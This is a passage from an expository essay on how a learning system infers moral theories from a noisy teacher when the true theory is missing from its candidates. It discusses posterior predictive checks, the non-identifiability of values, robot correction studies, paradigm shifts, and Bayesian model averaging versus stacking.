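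The translation also depends on interpreting the supposition through the most similar world, which Sprenger doesn't require. He can calculate a likelihood from any world in which the hypothesis governs the system, and he treats similarity between worlds as one possible basis for a prior. He describes his approach and Vassend's as compatible.

If one candidate is true and the learner's measure ranks the truth strictly above everything else, both readings give the same number as the ordinary reading. Otherwise they can differ greatly from it. On the verisimilitude reading, System B's near-certainty in E means E is almost certainly closer to the truth than U. On the suppositional reading, it means that if one of the two were true, it would almost certainly be E.

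Neither reading implies that E is probably right about HARM cases. All of System B's evidence for E comes from BURDEN cases. The teacher rejects the act in nine out of ten HARM cases, but System B still predicts approval in the next one.

### Acting on such credences

Expected choiceworthiness weights each theory by the probability that it is true, so a learner that believes all its candidates are false would have to give each one a weight of 0. It could instead weight each candidate by the probability that it is the closest to the truth, but it would then need a reason to act on the result.

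We usually link credences to action through a willingness to bet, as with the 10 cents for a bet on a digit of π. Sprenger points out that we would not bet on the truth of a hypothesis that belongs to a highly idealised model. On his account, a posterior commits us only to hypothetical odds, the ones we would accept if the model were correct. System B should therefore pay nothing for a bet that E is true, however high E's posterior is. It could reasonably bet that E is closer to the truth than U, but deciding whether to injure someone is not a bet about which theory is closer to the truth.

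There is a correct way to calculate an expected value from the probabilities of being closest. Leaving ties aside, the expected value of an option is

Σ P(T is closest) × (expected value of the option, given that T is closest),

where the sum covers all the candidates. If being closest guaranteed being true, the second factor would simply be T's own valuation. When T may be closest and still false, the learner also has to consider how the truth might differ from T.

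Suppose that in a HARM case, injuring one person spares five others. U and E both assign the act a value of +4 compared with doing nothing, but the true theory assigns it −20. If System B averages over U and E, the act's expected value is +4 whatever its credences are, so System B injures the person. Now suppose System B also allows for a chance x that both theories are wrong about HARM, in which case the act is worth −20. The expected value is then 4(1 − x) − 20x, which is negative once x exceeds one in six. System B could therefore be practically certain that E is the closest candidate and still have good reason not to injure the person.

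The credence in the second-closest theory can also cause problems. Suppose System B starts with equal credences and hears a single "not permissible" about BURDEN, so it gives E 90% and U 10%. It then considers an act that U values at +1,000 and E at −100. The weighted sum is 100 − 90 = +10, so it performs the act. If the 10% were the probability that U is true, the formula would support that choice. But if it is only the probability that U is closer than E, the benefit might be worth much less than U implies. If it were worth 500 instead of 1,000, the sum would be −40.

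Both examples arise because being closest to the truth only means being closer than the other candidates. A theory that is wrong in 1% of cases and one that is wrong in 45% can each be almost certain to be the closest on its list, if every rival is worse. The second-closest theory may be nearly as good as the closest or morally disastrous, and we can't tell which from its probability of being closest.

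A learner could estimate how far a theory is from the truth by calculating its expected truthlikeness, which is the theory's average closeness to each possible truth, weighted by the probability of that truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Expected Truthlikeness* uses the claim that there are seven planets to show how this differs from probability. We know that there are eight, so the claim has a probability of 0, but no false answer is closer to the truth.

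The average has to include the truth among its possibilities, and System B's does not. Closeness here is the share of cases in which two theories give the same verdict. A learner that considered all eight possible patterns of verdicts on the three types of case would correctly come to put E's closeness to the truth at about 70% under mix 1. System B considers only U and E, so once it is nearly certain of E, it puts E's closeness at nearly 100%. The first learner would no longer need E, because by the time it could measure E's faults accurately it would already have the true pattern of verdicts.

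### Defining closeness by the decision

Vassend's view that closeness depends on one's goal suggests a way to make rank more relevant to action. A learner could measure a theory's distance from the truth by its largest error in valuing any option. If that distance is δ, the option the theory ranks highest can be at most 2δ worse than the best one, because the theory's value for each of the two options is off by at most δ.

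The closest theory would then have the best guarantee, but the guarantee is useless if δ is large, and the probability that a theory is closest doesn't determine how large δ is. If U and E both make their worst errors about HARM, and those errors are the same, the two theories are equally close by this measure. System B's preference for E would then disappear, but both theories would still recommend injuring people. As with stakes, measuring the errors also requires some view of the true valuations.

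Defining closeness by the decision would also give the learner different credences for different purposes. Someone advising a hospital that faces only HARM cases should regard R as the closest of System A's candidates, while someone advising a tax authority that faces only TRANSFER cases should regard U as the closest. These conclusions don't conflict, since "closest" means something different in each. But the usual formula for expected choiceworthiness uses a single credence in each theory for every decision.

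Vassend accepts that goals should influence the probabilities when every candidate is false, whereas standard Bayesian decision theory lets them influence only the utilities. He argues that anyone who prefers one known falsehood to another must be ranking them somehow, and that no ranking is correct for every purpose. If he is right, a learner must consider their goals when deciding how much credence each false theory deserves.

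### Using the numbers only to predict

A more modest option is to use the posterior to predict the teacher's answers and to leave moral decisions to some other method. Averaging the candidates' predictions makes sense under Sprenger's supposition, but he says we should treat the result with caution if the model is highly idealised. He compares such a result to an engineer's calculation of a cannonball's path that leaves out air resistance. The engineer corrects the calculation with experience and judgement before relying on it.

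System B's predictions can at least be checked. It keeps predicting approval in HARM cases, but the teacher rarely approves. The model checking that the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi recommend could reveal this mismatch. If System B corrected its predictions to match the teacher's record, and then did only what it predicted the teacher would approve, it would stop injuring people in HARM cases.

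That policy still depends on the moral assumption that the teacher's approval is a good guide to what is permissible. It also makes E unnecessary for familiar cases, because the teacher's record alone would produce the same decisions. A theory is most useful for cases nobody has asked the teacher about, and in those cases System B has no record to correct it with.

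## Telling a missing theory from a mistaken teacher

In 100 typical cases of mix 1, the teacher contradicts E 34 times. If E were true and the teacher erred 10% of the time, we would expect about ten contradictions, and the chance of 34 or more would be less than one in ten billion. System B is almost certain of E anyway, because its posterior compares E only with U, which the teacher contradicts 58 times.

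Evidence that counts equally against every candidate cancels out of Bayes' rule. The sum in the rule's denominator shrinks when all the candidates predict badly, but a small sum alone doesn't show that they do, since any particular run of 100 answers is improbable. E gives this run a probability of about 10^−37. To see that this is bad, the learner has to compare it with the probability of about 10^−14 that E would typically give a run from a teacher who really followed E, and updating doesn't include that comparison.

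Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, compare the scientist to an employer who can't fully rely on an employee. The employee is an ideal Bayesian reasoner who is certain, as the scientist is not, that one of the listed hypotheses is exactly true. Under mild conditions, such a reasoner gives probability 1 to eventually finding the truth, even when the truth is missing from its list. So the scientist has to check the reasoner's work by some other means.

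### Checking predictions against the answers

The method Gelman and Shalizi recommend is the posterior predictive check. For a moral learner it would go like this:

1. Draw a theory at random according to the posterior, along with a noise rate if the learner is unsure of that too.
2. Simulate a teacher who follows that theory with that noise rate, and record the simulated answers to the same cases.
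3. Calculate a test statistic, which is a number that summarises a set of answers, such as how many contradict E.
4. Repeat this many times and see where the real answers fall among the simulated ones.

The share of simulated sets with a higher statistic than the real one is a p-value. If it is tiny, the learner's model would almost never produce answers like the real ones. A large p-value supports the model only if the check would probably have failed had the model been wrong, a property the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severity.

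Gelman and Shalizi usually prefer graphs to p-values. In a study of American voters, Gelman and his co-workers first used a model in which income had the same effect on voting in every state. When they plotted the survey averages against the model's curves, the two didn't match. They then let the effect vary by state and found a much wider gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true.

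Listing both models and comparing their posteriors, as a more orthodox Bayesian might recommend, would have worked only for someone who had already thought of the second model. A check can show that something is wrong with a model even when nobody has a replacement. Gelman and Shalizi's example is Newtonian physics around 1900, when the orbit of Mercury and several other anomalies made it clear that something was wrong before anyone had relativity or quantum mechanics.

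The aim is to find out whether the mismatch between the model and the data is large and what pattern it follows. Proving the model false is not enough, because almost any model would fail given enough data. If the teacher erred in 11% of TRANSFER cases and 9% of the others, a long enough record would reveal the difference, but nobody would need a new moral theory to explain it.

### When the learner estimates the noise rate

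System B's mismatch is easy to spot because its noise rate is fixed at 10%. Many learners instead estimate the noise rate from the evidence, which seems more reasonable because nobody knows in advance how often a teacher errs. When both systems do so under mix 1, System B estimates that the teacher errs 34% of the time and System A, which holds R, estimates 42%, although the true rate is 10%.

Estimating the rate does make both systems less overconfident. At 34% noise, an answer that fits one theory but not the other multiplies the odds between them by about two instead of nine. Suppose each system starts by treating every noise rate from 0% to 50% as equally likely. After 100 typical cases, System B's odds on E are about 900 to one instead of 8 × 10^22, and System A's odds on R are about 17 to one instead of 2 × 10^15. As with tempered updating, the odds still grow without limit as more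 answers come in.

The drawback is that the warning disappears. System B now predicts 34 contradictions in 100 cases and gets 34. Checking the total number of contradictions can't reveal the problem, because the learner has adjusted the noise rate to match that total. Splitting the answers by type of case makes the problem visible again.

| Type of case | Answers | Contradictions of E, expected at 34% noise | Contradictions of E, actual | Contradictions of R, expected at 42% noise | Contradictions of R, actual |
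|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | 30 | 10.2 | 27 | 12.6 | 3 |
| BURDEN | 30 | 10.2 | 3 | 12.6 | 3 |
| TRANSFER | 40 | 13.6 | 4 | 16.8 | 36 |
| All | 100 | 34 | 34 | 42 | 42 |

The teacher contradicts E in 90% of HARM cases and 10% of the rest. Even allowing for System B's remaining uncertainty about the noise rate, fewer than one simulated set in ten million would have 27 or more contradictions in HARM cases. Gelman and Shalizi point out that under most statistical models, errors should have no pattern, so a pattern is a sign that the model has left something out.

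This check depends on choosing the right split. If System B sorted the questions by length or by the day the teacher answered them, every group would show about 34% contradictions and nothing would look wrong. Gelman and Shalizi advise choosing a statistic sensitive to the particular error one fears. That is hard when the error is a moral consideration nobody has thought of. A learner could try many splits, but some would look suspicious by chance, so it would need fresh answers to confirm whatever it found.

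The learner also has to record more than the total number of contradictions. If E is true and the noise rate is the same everywhere, that total is all the learner needs from the answers to estimate the rate. But a learner that trusted this model and stored only the total would lose the evidence against the model.

### Two explanations with the same likelihood

Suppose System B runs the check and E fails on HARM. The result doesn't show why. The true theory might differ from E about injury, or E might be true and the teacher might have a bias that leads to the wrong answer in 90% of HARM cases.

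More answers of the same kind can't settle this. On both explanations, the teacher says "not permissible" in 90% of HARM cases and 10% of TRANSFER cases, so every answer has the same probability and the odds between the explanations never move. And if the learner may choose a separate noise rate for each type of case, every theory fits the answers perfectly:

| Theory taken to be true | Teacher's error rate, HARM | BURDEN | TRANSFER |
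|---|---|---|---|
| True theory | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| E | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| R | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| U | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Reverse of the true theory | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The table is a small instance of a general result. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study a machine that tries to infer what a person wants from how the person acts. They model the person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function records how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward function is.

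Watching the person for longer or in more situations does not help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine can already predict the behaviour perfectly. If the machine picks the wrong reward function and acts on it, the loss can be at least half the largest possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler pairs makes the problem worse, because it favours absurd pairs over realistic ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any pair that fits has to contain a full description of the behaviour, and some absurd pairs contain hardly anything else. Examples are a person who behaves this way despite wanting nothing, a perfectly rational person who wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, and a person who always does the opposite of what they want. A realistic pair needs much more detail, such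 as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems weaker for wine.

This last part of the argument is less secure than the theorem. Program length depends on the programming language, so the results hold only for languages that meet Armstrong and Mindermann's definition of "reasonable". They conjecture that realistic accounts are complicated, and give qualitative support for this.

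The running example has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The true theory is E with an exception for injuring people. The biased teacher is an ordinary teacher with an exception for judging injuries. Either way the learner adds one exception, so simplicity is little reason to put it in the theory rather than the teacher. The last row of the table corresponds to the person who does the opposite of what they want. It is as simple as the first row, with a single error rate throughout.

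Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what people value or how they go wrong that observation alone can't supply. They argue that people must already share some of these, because people often agree about when someone is being irrational. In the example, it would be enough to assume that the teacher is right more often than wrong about every type of case. Only the first row satisfies this assumption. But someone who thinks the teacher has a bias about injury will reject it for HARM, the one type of case where System B needs it.

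A learner can also go wrong because its model of the teacher allows for too few kinds of error. Steinhardt and Evans give an example in a 2017 post about inferring values from behaviour. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. One learner assumes that she is rational apart from random noise, and it estimates the level of noise. A rational person would do the task at once or never, so after six days of waiting this learner is very confident that she doesn't care about it. When she does the task after all, the learner concludes that her choices were mostly noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns roughly to where it started. A second learner allows that she may give too much weight to the present, and it never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

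The first learner treats procrastination, a regular pattern, as random error, just as System B does with the teacher's views about injury. Skalse and Abate say in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the same worry applies to all the common models in this field, because the link between what people want and what they do is much more complex than any of them.

Good prediction also doesn't guarantee that the learner has the values right. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring job for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring jobs predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but a slight mistake about how the job leads to the goal might bring its score below 99%. Choosing a model by its predictions could therefore get the person's values completely wrong. Steinhardt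 and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to values and concentrating on getting those right.

### Whether to trust the teacher about injury

The philosopher Peter Singer has given reasons to think the teacher is mistaken. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), he notes that people usually argue against a moral theory by showing that it conflicts with common intuitions. If those intuitions are just the "biological residue of our evolutionary history", he says, it is unclear why they should carry any weight.

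He applies this to ways of causing harm in *Should We Trust Our Moral Intuitions?* (2007). He sees no ethical significance in whether a method of harming people has existed for most of our evolutionary history or is fairly new. In his view, killing people with bombs is no better than clubbing them to death, and one death is surely a lesser tragedy than five, however it comes about. On this view, the teacher's answers about HARM reflect human evolution more than whether the act is wrong, and System B may keep E.

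If Singer is right about where the answers come from, the teacher would say "not permissible" about 90% of the time whether or not the act was permissible, so the answers would be no evidence either way. This would remove an objection to E without supporting it. System B's view about HARM should go back to what it was before the teacher answered, and System B would need some other reason to think that injuring one person to spare several is permissible.

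Singer has such a reason, the claim that one death is a lesser tragedy than five. But if that judgment is also an intuition, he needs to explain why he trusts it and discounts the others. The same problem applies to the teacher's answers about BURDEN and TRANSFER, since concern for the needy may also have an evolutionary history. A learner that discounted every judgment with such a history might have no evidence left.

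Having an evolutionary cause doesn't make a judgment unreliable. Our eyesight evolved, and we have good reason to trust it in ordinary conditions. *The Epistemology of Ethical Intuitions* mentions a similar defence by James Woodward and John Allman, who regard quick emotional reactions as harmless shortcuts to conclusions that we could also reach in other ways. The teacher's answers about HARM might then be a sign of a sound moral principle that nobody has yet put on System B's list. They look like one, because the teacher is as consistent about injury as about BURDEN and TRANSFER. Confusion would probably produce more scattered answers, but a strong bias would also produce consistent ones.

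System B could look for a different kind of evidence by varying details of the HARM cases that both explanations treat as irrelevant. If the teacher objected to injuring someone by hand but not by remote control, that would support Singer's explanation. Even this test relies on the normative assumption that the method of injury makes no moral difference. Someone who thinks the method does matter morally could take the same answers as evidence for another missing theory.

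The learner could also ask the teacher to reconsider. The best-known version of this is John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together. Singer (2005), in *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism*, rejects it as a way of testing moral theories. A bias that has shaped people's judgments can also shape the principles they adjust to fit them. Armstrong and Mindermann note that what people say about their own values can depend on something as trivial as the order of the questions, so the learner would have to decide which of the teacher's reconsidered answers to believe.

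System B may have to act before anyone settles this. With the values in the earlier example, it should not injure one person to spare five unless it is more than five-sixths sure that the teacher is biased. With other values, less certainty could be enough to justify acting, for instance if refusing to act left thousands of people to die.

### Robots that learn less from what they cannot explain

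Roboticists studied a physical version of this problem in 2018. A person might push a robot arm to keep it away from their body, but none of the robot's candidate objectives may involve distance from people. If the push also moves the arm closer to the table, the robot may conclude that the person wants it to stay near the table.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, had the robot estimate how well its candidates explained each push. The method gives a push u a probability proportional to

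e^(−β × cost of u),

where the cost combines the effort of pushing with how bad the resulting movement is according to the candidate objective. The number β is like a noise rate in reverse. When β is large, people nearly always choose the best push for their objective, and when β is 0, they push at random. Earlier methods fixed β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimated it from each push.

Their robot compared the push with the gentlest one that would have had the same effect on the features it knew about. If someone pushed mostly sideways and the arm also moved closer to the table, a straight downward push would have lowered it as much with less effort, so the person probably wasn't thinking about the table. The robot then estimated a low β and changed its objective very little.

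Bobu and colleagues first asked 12 people to correct a seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a cup. The estimates of β were significantly higher when the robot's model included the feature the person was trying to correct. In the main experiment, another 12 people taught the robot four tasks, using both the new method and one with fixed β. The robot's model included the feature that needed correcting in only two of the four tasks.

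When the feature was missing, the robot's movements were significantly closer to the desired ones with the new method. When it was present, the two methods did about equally well. The participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but they didn't find the robot significantly better at completing the tasks or at understanding what they wanted. Only 12 people took part, and ten of them had technical backgrounds.

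*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to full demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole movement. The robot's candidates combined three goals: moving efficiently, staying near the table and staying away from a laptop. Twelve people gave demonstrations in each of four situations.

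- **Avoiding the laptop:** The robot knew about this, and ten of the 12 demonstrations led it to the right objective with high confidence.
- **Avoiding the person's body:** The robot did not know about this. It spread its credence almost evenly over all the objectives and gave most weight to the lowest values of β, as Bobu and colleagues had hoped.
- **Avoiding the body from a different starting position:** Some people's movements also happened to avoid the laptop. From a demonstration of this kind, the robot became confident that the person cared about the laptop.
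- **Staying near the table:** The robot knew about this, but its formula rewarded dropping to the table at once, and most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy, and the robot needed all 12 to identify the objective clearly.

The last two results show the same confusion as the moral case. Low confidence can mean the right objective is missing or just that people are bad at demonstrating it, and high confidence can come from a wrong objective that happens to fit. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may mistake a missing objective for slight noise, especially if it has many candidates to choose from. They think only much more, and more varied, input would reveal the problem.

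Bobu and colleagues suggest that when confidence is low, the robot could stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the correction and carry on. Ignoring it may be sensible for a robot that mustn't learn odd habits, but it would be a serious mistake for System B, because the HARM answers it can't explain are the only ones that point to the missing theory. System B would keep permitting injuries and would no longer count the teacher's objections against anything.

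### Whether misfit drives wrong theories out

A badly fitting family of theories might be abandoned once someone proposes a better one. Ba (2021), in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, studies when this happens. In Ba's setup, a person starts with one model of the world and knows of one rival. They act on their current model and update their beliefs within it, but they also track the Bayes factor, which is the probability the rival gives to the outcomes so far divided by the probability the current model gives to them. They switch to the rival when this ratio passes a threshold.

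If System B followed this rule with E as its model and the true theory as the rival, it would switch after about 13 cases on average under mix 1, given a threshold of 1,000 to one. The true theory gains 0.527 nats on E per case under that mix. System B would drop E because the teacher would keep answering questions about HARM.

The outcome can be different when people's actions determine what they observe. Ba proves that a wrong model can survive against every rival, including the correct one, if it has a self-confirming equilibrium that the person has some chance of settling into. In such an equilibrium, the model predicts exactly what the person observes given how they act, and acting that way is best if the model is true. For example, investors who are extremely pessimistic about the stock market stay out of it, so they never see the returns that would prove them wrong, while extreme optimists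 trade and gradually learn what the market is like.

System B could end up in the pessimists' position just by trying to learn efficiently. U and E differ only on BURDEN, so a learner trying to decide between them with as few questions as possible will ask only about BURDEN. The teacher then contradicts E 10% of the time, as expected, so E passes the predictive check. The Bayes factor between E and the true theory stays at exactly one because the two agree on BURDEN.

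A few random questions would break this pattern. If System B drew one question in ten from mix 1 and asked about BURDEN in the rest, about 30 of its first 1,000 questions would concern HARM, and the teacher would contradict E in about 27 of them. A learner that assumed the true theory was on its list would rate most of the random questions as wasteful.

To survive against every rival, a model also needs what Ba calls an entrenched prior, meaning that the person must start out close to the self-confirming belief. If their credence is spread more widely, some possible rival would always make them give up their model. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, a later version of the paper, adds that a simple wrong model with an entrenched prior can be harder to dislodge than a complex correct one, even with infinite data. Adding rivals without limit does not solve this problem, since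 Ba finds that even the true model may then fail to last. Some rival will fit the data better by luck, much as one of Grünwald and Langford's infinitely many classifiers always has a perfect record.

People may also fail to notice that their data don't fit their model. Ba contrasts this switching rule with a model by Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, in which people realise they are wrong when they see something implausible, but pay attention only to data that are relevant under their current model. A learner that stored the total number of contradictions but discarded the case types could miss a poor fit for the same reason.

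We could also test a model by how well its followers do instead of how well it fits the evidence. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober 2020, revised 2025) considers a society of two groups with different models of the world. People meet in pairs to play a game, and each believes whichever version of their own group's model best fits what they have seen. The group that earns more grows. The correct model counts as stable if its followers earn at least as much as newcomers who hold the other model, whenever those newcomers are rare enough.

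A correct model isn't always stable. A newcomer can succeed by falsely believing that the outcome depends only on their own choices. In bargaining, for example, someone with this belief might hold out for a large share, and an opponent who understood this might do best to give in. The false belief helps its holder because other people respond to it. He and Libgober also show that followers of a wrong model can do badly while they are rare and well once they are common, because they draw different conclusions from meeting each other than from meeting outsiders.

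Although He and Libgober's games are not about morality, and Systems A and B don't compete with anyone, groups with different moral views do bargain with each other, and customers do choose between advisers. If a family of moral theories spreads because its followers get their way, or because people like its advice, its spread is little evidence that it contains the true theory.

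## Whether a mixture of theories can stand in for the missing one

A learner without the true theory might still combine the theories it has. R gives the right verdict in every HARM case, E gives it in every TRANSFER case, and both are right about BURDEN, so at least one of them matches the missing theory in every case. Whether a combination recovers those verdicts depends on what the learner combines and how it chooses the weights.

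A learner with 40% credence in R and 60% in E predicts the teacher's next answer by averaging the two theories' predictions with those weights. A learner that uses a 40:60 mixture only as a forecasting formula makes the same prediction. The first learner, however, believes that a single theory lies behind all the answers and that it may well be R. Using the formula requires only the belief that it predicts well, so a learner who thinks both theories are false can use it without contradiction.

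### Averaging and stacking

In Bayesian model averaging, the learner weights each candidate's prediction by its posterior credence. If the learner starts with equal credence in U, R and E, the odds on E against R after 100 typical cases of mix 1 are 9^8, or about 43 million to one. The average is then practically the same as E alone.

Stacking, which Yao and colleagues recommend when the truth is not among the candidates, chooses the weights differently. For each answer in the record, the learner fits every candidate to the other answers and notes the probability that candidate assigns to the omitted answer. The learner then finds the nonnegative weights, summing to 1, that give the blended predictions the highest total log-likelihood. U, R and E have fixed noise rates and nothing else to fit, so here the learner only has to find the weights.

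With w_k as the weight on candidate k and p_k(y) as the probability it gives to an answer y, the two methods score a record of answers as follows:

- **Averaging:** Σ w_k × [p_k(y₁) × p_k(y₂) × … × p_k(yₙ)]
- **Stacking:** [Σ w_k p_k(y₁)] × [Σ w_k p_k(y₂)] × … × [Σ w_k p_k(yₙ)]

Averaging adds up the candidates' scores for the whole record. A theory that predicts half the answers well and half badly gets a tiny score, so its good predictions contribute very little. Stacking blends the candidates' predictions for each answer, so R can account for some answers and E for others.

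Averaging makes sense from the learner's own point of view. *Bayesian Aggregation* (Yao, 2019) shows that if the learner assumes one of its candidates is true and uses its posterior to forecast future answers, it will expect its posterior credences to be the weights that predict best. Stacking gives different weights because it chooses them by how well the mixture predicts actual answers, not forecast ones.

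Yao also notes that stacking is unaffected by duplicates, whereas averaging can do very badly when the list contains many similar weak models. This matters in ethics because there is no agreed way to count theories. If someone lists five versions of utilitarianism that give the same verdicts and gives every entry the same prior, utilitarianism starts with five times the credence of R. Stacking weights don't depend on the prior, and the five versions would share the weight a single version would have had.

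### What averaging guarantees

Averaging does have one guarantee that holds even if every candidate is false. Let π_k be the prior of candidate k, and P_k the probability it gives to the whole sequence of answers. The average gives the sequence the probability

P = Σ π_k P_k ≥ π_k P_k,

because no term in the sum is negative. Taking logarithms and reversing the signs gives

−ln P ≤ −ln P_k + ln (1/π_k).

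The left-hand side is the learner's total log loss. The probability of the sequence is the product of the probabilities the learner gave to each answer just before hearing it, so the negative logarithm of that probability is the sum of the losses on individual answers. The learner's total loss therefore exceeds that of the best candidate by at most ln(1/prior).

With equal priors on three theories, the limit is ln 3, or 1.1 nats, however many answers the teacher gives. For a theory with a prior of one in a million, the limit is 13.8 nats. The proof requires no assumptions about where the answers come from, so the limit holds even if the teacher changes her mind or tries to mislead the learner.

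However, the guarantee is only relative to the best single candidate. Under mix 1, that is E, which loses 0.527 nats per case compared with the true process. The guarantee means that the learner's total loss stays close to E's, but E's total loss keeps growing.

A learner can extend the guarantee to a particular mixture by listing it as another candidate. If the learner gives a mixture of R and E a prior of one quarter, its total loss can exceed the mixture's by at most ln 4, about 1.4 nats. Yao and colleagues would ideally build one larger model that includes the separate models as special cases, but they say this can take a lot of conceptual and computational work.

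### The best fixed weights

For U, R and E under mix 1, the best weights are 0 on U, 3/7 on R and 4/7 on E. U gets no weight because it differs from E only in BURDEN cases, where E already predicts the teacher perfectly. R and E agree in BURDEN cases, so their relative weights matter only in HARM and TRANSFER cases.

All three theories treat HARM and TRANSFER alike, since U and E permit both and R forbids both. Any fixed mixture must therefore give "not permissible" the same probability in both types of case. The best single figure is the rate at which the teacher gives that answer across the two types:

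(0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) / 0.7 = 0.443.

With weight w on R, the mixture gives the answer a probability of 0.1 + 0.8w, which equals 0.443 when w is 3/7.

| Probability of "not permissible" | True process | R | E | 3/7 R and 4/7 E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | 90% | 90% | 10% | 44% |
| BURDEN | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| TRANSFER | 10% | 90% | 10% | 44% |
| Divergence under mix 1 | 0 | 0.703 | 0.527 | 0.253 |

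The mixture's divergence is less than half of E's. Over 100 cases, its total log loss is about 27 nats lower than E's, a much larger difference than the 1.1 nats in the guarantee. But the mixture still gives E's answer the higher probability in every row. A learner that acts on the likelier verdict will therefore injure people in HARM cases, as it would if it believed E, though with less confidence. No other fixed weights would get both HARM and TRANSFER right, because any fixed weights give the same answer to both.

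Yao, Pirš and colleagues (2021) prove in *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* that when the candidates' predictions are clearly different, each stacking weight is close to the share of observations that the candidate predicts better than its rivals. Outside BURDEN, where R and E tie, R predicts better whenever the teacher says "not permissible". That happens in 31 of every 70 cases, or 44%, against an exact weight of 43%. The weight is thus not the probability that R is true, and R can get a large weight even though E is closer to the truth overall. Yao therefore advises against discarding models with small weights.

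Stacking also behaves better than averaging when candidates are tied. If HARM and TRANSFER cases are equally common, the posterior swings between near-certainty in R and near-certainty in E, while the stacking weights settle at one half each. If the vague theory V were on the list, averaging would settle on it under mix 1. Stacking would give V no weight, because a mixture of R and E already makes uncertain predictions about HARM and TRANSFER, and adding V would only weaken the confident prediction about BURDEN.

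The weights still depend on the mix of cases. Under mix 2, the best weight on R falls to 1/9. A learner that kept its weights from mix 1 would then have a divergence of 0.273, worse than the 0.176 it would get from E alone.

### A test on models written by a language model

Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, compared the two methods on lists of models written by a language model. Nobody would expect such a list to contain the true model. They gave Qwen2.5 Coder 32B a description of a forecasting problem, had it write 250 candidate programs, and kept the ones that ran. The problems were to predict US counties' expected annual losses from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires. For each hazard, they trained the programs on 20 counties and tested them on ten others.

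| Hazard | Largest weight, averaging | Largest weights, stacking | Test score, averaging | Test score, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

Averaging put almost all the weight on a single program each time, as the theory predicts, while stacking divided it between two or three. For hurricanes, the program with almost all the weight under averaging got almost none under stacking. Yet the test scores (log-likelihoods, so higher is better) barely differed. Stacking scored slightly higher than averaging for wildfires, slightly lower for hurricanes and the same for floods.

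Bhide and colleagues conclude that stacking represents uncertainty about the models better without making the predictions worse. But in the flood example, moving 41% of the weight to another program left the score unchanged to three decimal places, so the two programs were probably making nearly the same predictions. If so, we can learn little about uncertainty from how the weight is divided between them.

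The test was also a weak one for stacking because it had only ten test counties per hazard, the left-out probabilities were approximations, and the method penalised weights that strayed from those of averaging. Bhide and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on how good and how varied the programs are. R and E are an unusually favourable pair in this respect, because each is right about a large group of cases where the other is wrong.

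### Weights that depend on the case

If the weights may differ between types of case, the learner can follow R about HARM, E about TRANSFER and either of them about BURDEN. It then gives the true verdict in every case, and its divergence is zero.

Yao, Pirš and colleagues developed hierarchical stacking to learn weights of this kind. They show why it can help with an example in which a number x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and an event then happens with probability x. One model ignores x and always predicts 50%, which is correct for anyone who doesn't know x. The other gives the probability as √x, which is wrong for nearly every x. The second model predicts better on average, with a log score of −0.58 against −0.69, but the first does better when x is between 0.25 and 0.67. Someone who knew this could predict better by switching between them according to x.

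One way to learn such weights is to run stacking separately on each type of case, but this overfits when a type is rare. If a type has come up only once, all its weight goes to a theory that fits that one answer, even though the teacher gets one answer in ten wrong. With a separate weight for every case, the learner would follow R whenever the teacher had said "not permissible" and E whenever she had said "permissible". In HARM and TRANSFER cases, where the two theories disagree, it would reproduce her record, including her mistakes.

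Hierarchical stacking is a compromise between giving each type of case its own weights and using one set for all types. The weight on theory k in cases of type j is proportional to e^α, where each α comes from a normal distribution with mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k. If σ_k is close to zero, all types share the same weights, and if it is very large, each type has its own. The learner estimates μ_k and σ_k from the data. A type with many answers then gets weights that fit those answers, while a type with few gets weights near the overall average. In an election forecast, this would let the weights vary by state while keeping those for states with few polls close to the rest.

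These weights also solve the problem of a changing mix of cases. Once the learner knows to follow R about HARM, it doesn't matter whether HARM cases make up 30% or 10% of the total, as long as the teacher keeps judging each type the same way.

As with the predictive check, the learner has to divide the cases by the right features. If it divided them by the length of the question, it would still permit HARM. It gives a new type of case roughly the average weights, so it again reaches E's verdict. And because the weights come from the teacher's answers, a teacher who is biased about injury will teach the learner to follow R for no good reason.

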